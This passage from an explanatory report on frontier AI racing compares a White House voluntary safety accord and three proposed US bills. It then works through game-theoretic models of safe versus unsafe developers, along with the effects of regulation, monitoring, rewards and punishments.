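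- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and how well aligned they are
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent board committee that oversees the results

Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) points out that the accord names no auditors and has no legal force. Gan adds that it sets no penalties, puts no limit on speed and doesn't require companies to publish what auditors find. The signatories say laws may follow. Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

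Gan expects no slowdown, because each lab still chooses its own pace and gains as much as before from arriving a month early. The audits might improve safety, but in the model, labs use part of any improvement to go faster. If safety research became a quarter more productive, the risk would fall from 75% to 63% if labs kept to their old speed. Racing labs would instead raise capability research from 50% to 61% of their compute, and the risk would be 66%.

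This calculation leaves out the most direct way an audit could help, by finding a specific danger and persuading the board to stop. Gan doesn't claim to measure how well the oversight would work. Audits could also make restraint easier by letting rivals check each other's hidden progress, but the companies would have to share the results.

The accord does little to favour either the leader or trailing developers. Meta and xAI, which had poor safety grades in 2025, signed alongside the leaders. The two companies may have found signing easy because nothing in the accord stops them from catching up.

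### What Congress might add

By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None had become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in what else they would do:

| Measure | Speed | Safety effort |
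|---|---|---|
| White House accord | No limit | Voluntary controls and audits |
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | No general limit, but the government could block a dangerous model | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model | Developers would have to satisfy the regulator first |
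| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | The government could limit how fast capabilities grow | Government evaluators inside companies, and liability for models' unintended actions against third parties |

The power to block sales of unsafe models changes developers' incentives even without a limit on how fast they can work, because finishing an unsafe system first is worth much less if they can't sell it. But a company could still use a blocked model internally to build the next one.

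Only the SAFE AI Act would allow something like Gan's common rule. It also combines a speed limit with liability, but liability to third parties doesn't cover the developer's own loss, which Tan's penalty must include. Most of the act's measures would not take effect for 18 months, as long as the whole takeoff lasts when Gan's three labs race. An American law would bind only companies within U.S. jurisdiction, so a leader that feared a foreign rival would still have a reason to hurry.

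### Do limits protect the companies in front?

Critics of such laws argue that leading companies want limits to keep out competitors, such as the cheaper Chinese developers that Stokel-Walker mentions. Whatever their motives, a limit can protect them, because the company in front stays there if everyone has to slow down equally. Compliance also costs a small company proportionally more. An audit that costs 5 takes a twelfth of a company's profit if it earns 60, and all of it if it earns 5. Another worry is that the accord's signatories, none of them a small developer, will meet regularly to set standards. Gan notes that such meetings may raise antitrust concerns. US guidance allows for agreements on standards, but authorities weigh their benefits against the harm to competition.

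Supporters can reply that a rule could apply only to the most capable models, so that a small developer would pay nothing until it got close to the frontier. That protects start-ups, but it imposes the cost just as a developer begins to threaten the leaders. A better reply is that the rule's design determines whom it protects. A limit on capability makes the leader wait while others catch up. A speed limit would hold some developers in second place, but a shared prize could compensate them.

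A rule can also favour the leader and still make the race safer. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a developer with a secure lead takes every precaution. So the criticism is a good reason to examine who wrote a rule and who can meet it, but it doesn't show that the race would be safer without the rule.

### When regulation helps and when it does harm

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, ask when regulation would improve a race at all. In their model, two developers need W steps to finish. In each round, a SAFE developer moves one step and pays a cost c. An UNSAFE developer pays nothing and moves u steps, where u is more than 1. The two share a market worth b per round in proportion to their speed. There is a chance q that an UNSAFE developer is found out, in which case it earns nothing that round. The payoffs to the developer named on the left are:

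| | Rival is SAFE | Rival is UNSAFE |
|---|---|---|
| **SAFE** | b/2 − c | (1 − q) × b/(u + 1) + q × b − c |
| **UNSAFE** | (1 − q) × ub/(u + 1) | (1 − q²) × b/2 |

The table shows the payoffs per round in Fernández Domingos and Han's laboratory race when b is 4, c is 1, u is 1.5 and there is no chance of being found out.

The first developer to finish also wins a prize B, which the developers split if they tie. A developer that always chooses UNSAFE has a chance R of a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. Developers tend to copy whichever strategy earns more.

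In a short race, the prize is so large that the income from each round hardly matters. If two SAFE developers each earn 1 per round on average, the other payoffs are:

| | Rival is always SAFE | Rival is always UNSAFE |
|---|---|---|
| **Always SAFE** | 1 | 0 |
| **Always UNSAFE** | 2u(1 − R) | u(1 − R) |

The speed u raises the payoffs in the bottom row because an UNSAFE developer finishes in fewer rounds and so earns more per round.

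Two SAFE developers do better than two UNSAFE ones if R is above 1 − 1/u. But SAFE spreads through the population only if it earns more against an even mix of both kinds of rival, which requires R to be above 1 − 1/(3u). When unsafe work is one and a half times as fast, the boundaries are 33% and 78%:

| Risk of a setback | Better for the developers | What they choose | Effect of enforcing safety |
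|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | UNSAFE | UNSAFE | Harmful |
| 33% to 78% | SAFE | UNSAFE | Helpful |
| Above 78% | SAFE | SAFE | Unnecessary |

These results count only what developers earn. A 30% chance of a setback may be a good bet for a company that loses only its own money, but not if the setback also injures other people. Counting that harm would lower the 33% boundary, so the model understates the case for regulation. With more than two developers, the middle range grows and the top one shrinks, because it is more likely that at least one of them is UNSAFE and wins.

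In a very long race, the income from each round matters more than the distant prize, and the chance of being found out becomes decisive. If q is 50% and the other values stay the same, SAFE spreads at any level of risk. But when R is below 33%, two UNSAFE developers would earn more than two SAFE ones, so Han and colleagues suggest lighter monitoring at those levels of risk. In a short race, the same monitoring achieves almost nothing. In one of their examples, an UNSAFE developer that is found out loses its share of a market worth 4, while the prize is 10,000.

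Today's AI companies earn large sums during the race, and a regulator could threaten that income. But some of them also expect a far larger prize once AI can improve itself. A fine based on current sales would do little to deter a company that thinks that point is close.

### Rewards and punishments between rivals

Speed decides a short race, so *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models SAFE developers that can change other developers' speed. They can slow an UNSAFE rival, for example by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to work with it, or speed up a SAFE one by sharing knowledge or staff. Either action also slows the developer that takes it.

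Punishment can work even when it slows the punisher as much as the rival. If it stops both, it favours safety throughout the range in which developers would otherwise make the wrong choice. A reward has to add more speed than it takes away. If it adds 1.5 to a rival's speed and takes 0.5 from the giver's, developers that give rewards can displace UNSAFE ones when the risk is above 56%, compared with 78% without rewards. Developers that give rewards remain rare, however, because other SAFE developers accept the help and give none.

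A trailing developer would welcome a reward for being careful, such as the knowledge given in return for restraint in Stafford and Trager's pact. It would resist punishment if it relied on neglecting safety to catch up. Rivals may use punishment to slow each other for purely commercial reasons, which is an argument for leaving it to a regulator.

Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) suggest that a regulator could influence most developers by targeting a few well-connected ones. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, they modelled the race on networks in which a few developers have many connections and most have few. Unsafe behaviour was much less common than when all developers were equally connected. This seems more relevant to the wider AI industry than to its frontier, where only a few companies compete.

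All these thresholds depend on developers copying successful strategies. People in the laboratory version of the race showed only a weak tendency to do this, so the exact percentages are a poor guide to policy.

When nobody knows how dangerous a technology is, Han and colleagues recommend rewards, because strong punishment could suppress useful work that carries little risk. Under the same uncertainty, Tan argues that if a disaster could be permanent, it is better to set the incentives too strong than too weak, because too much caution would only delay the technology's benefits. They disagree mainly because they have different disasters in mind. Han and colleagues consider a setback that falls on the developers in the race, so the losses from caution are large by comparison, while Tan considers a disaster that could destroy all the benefits that caution would have delayed.
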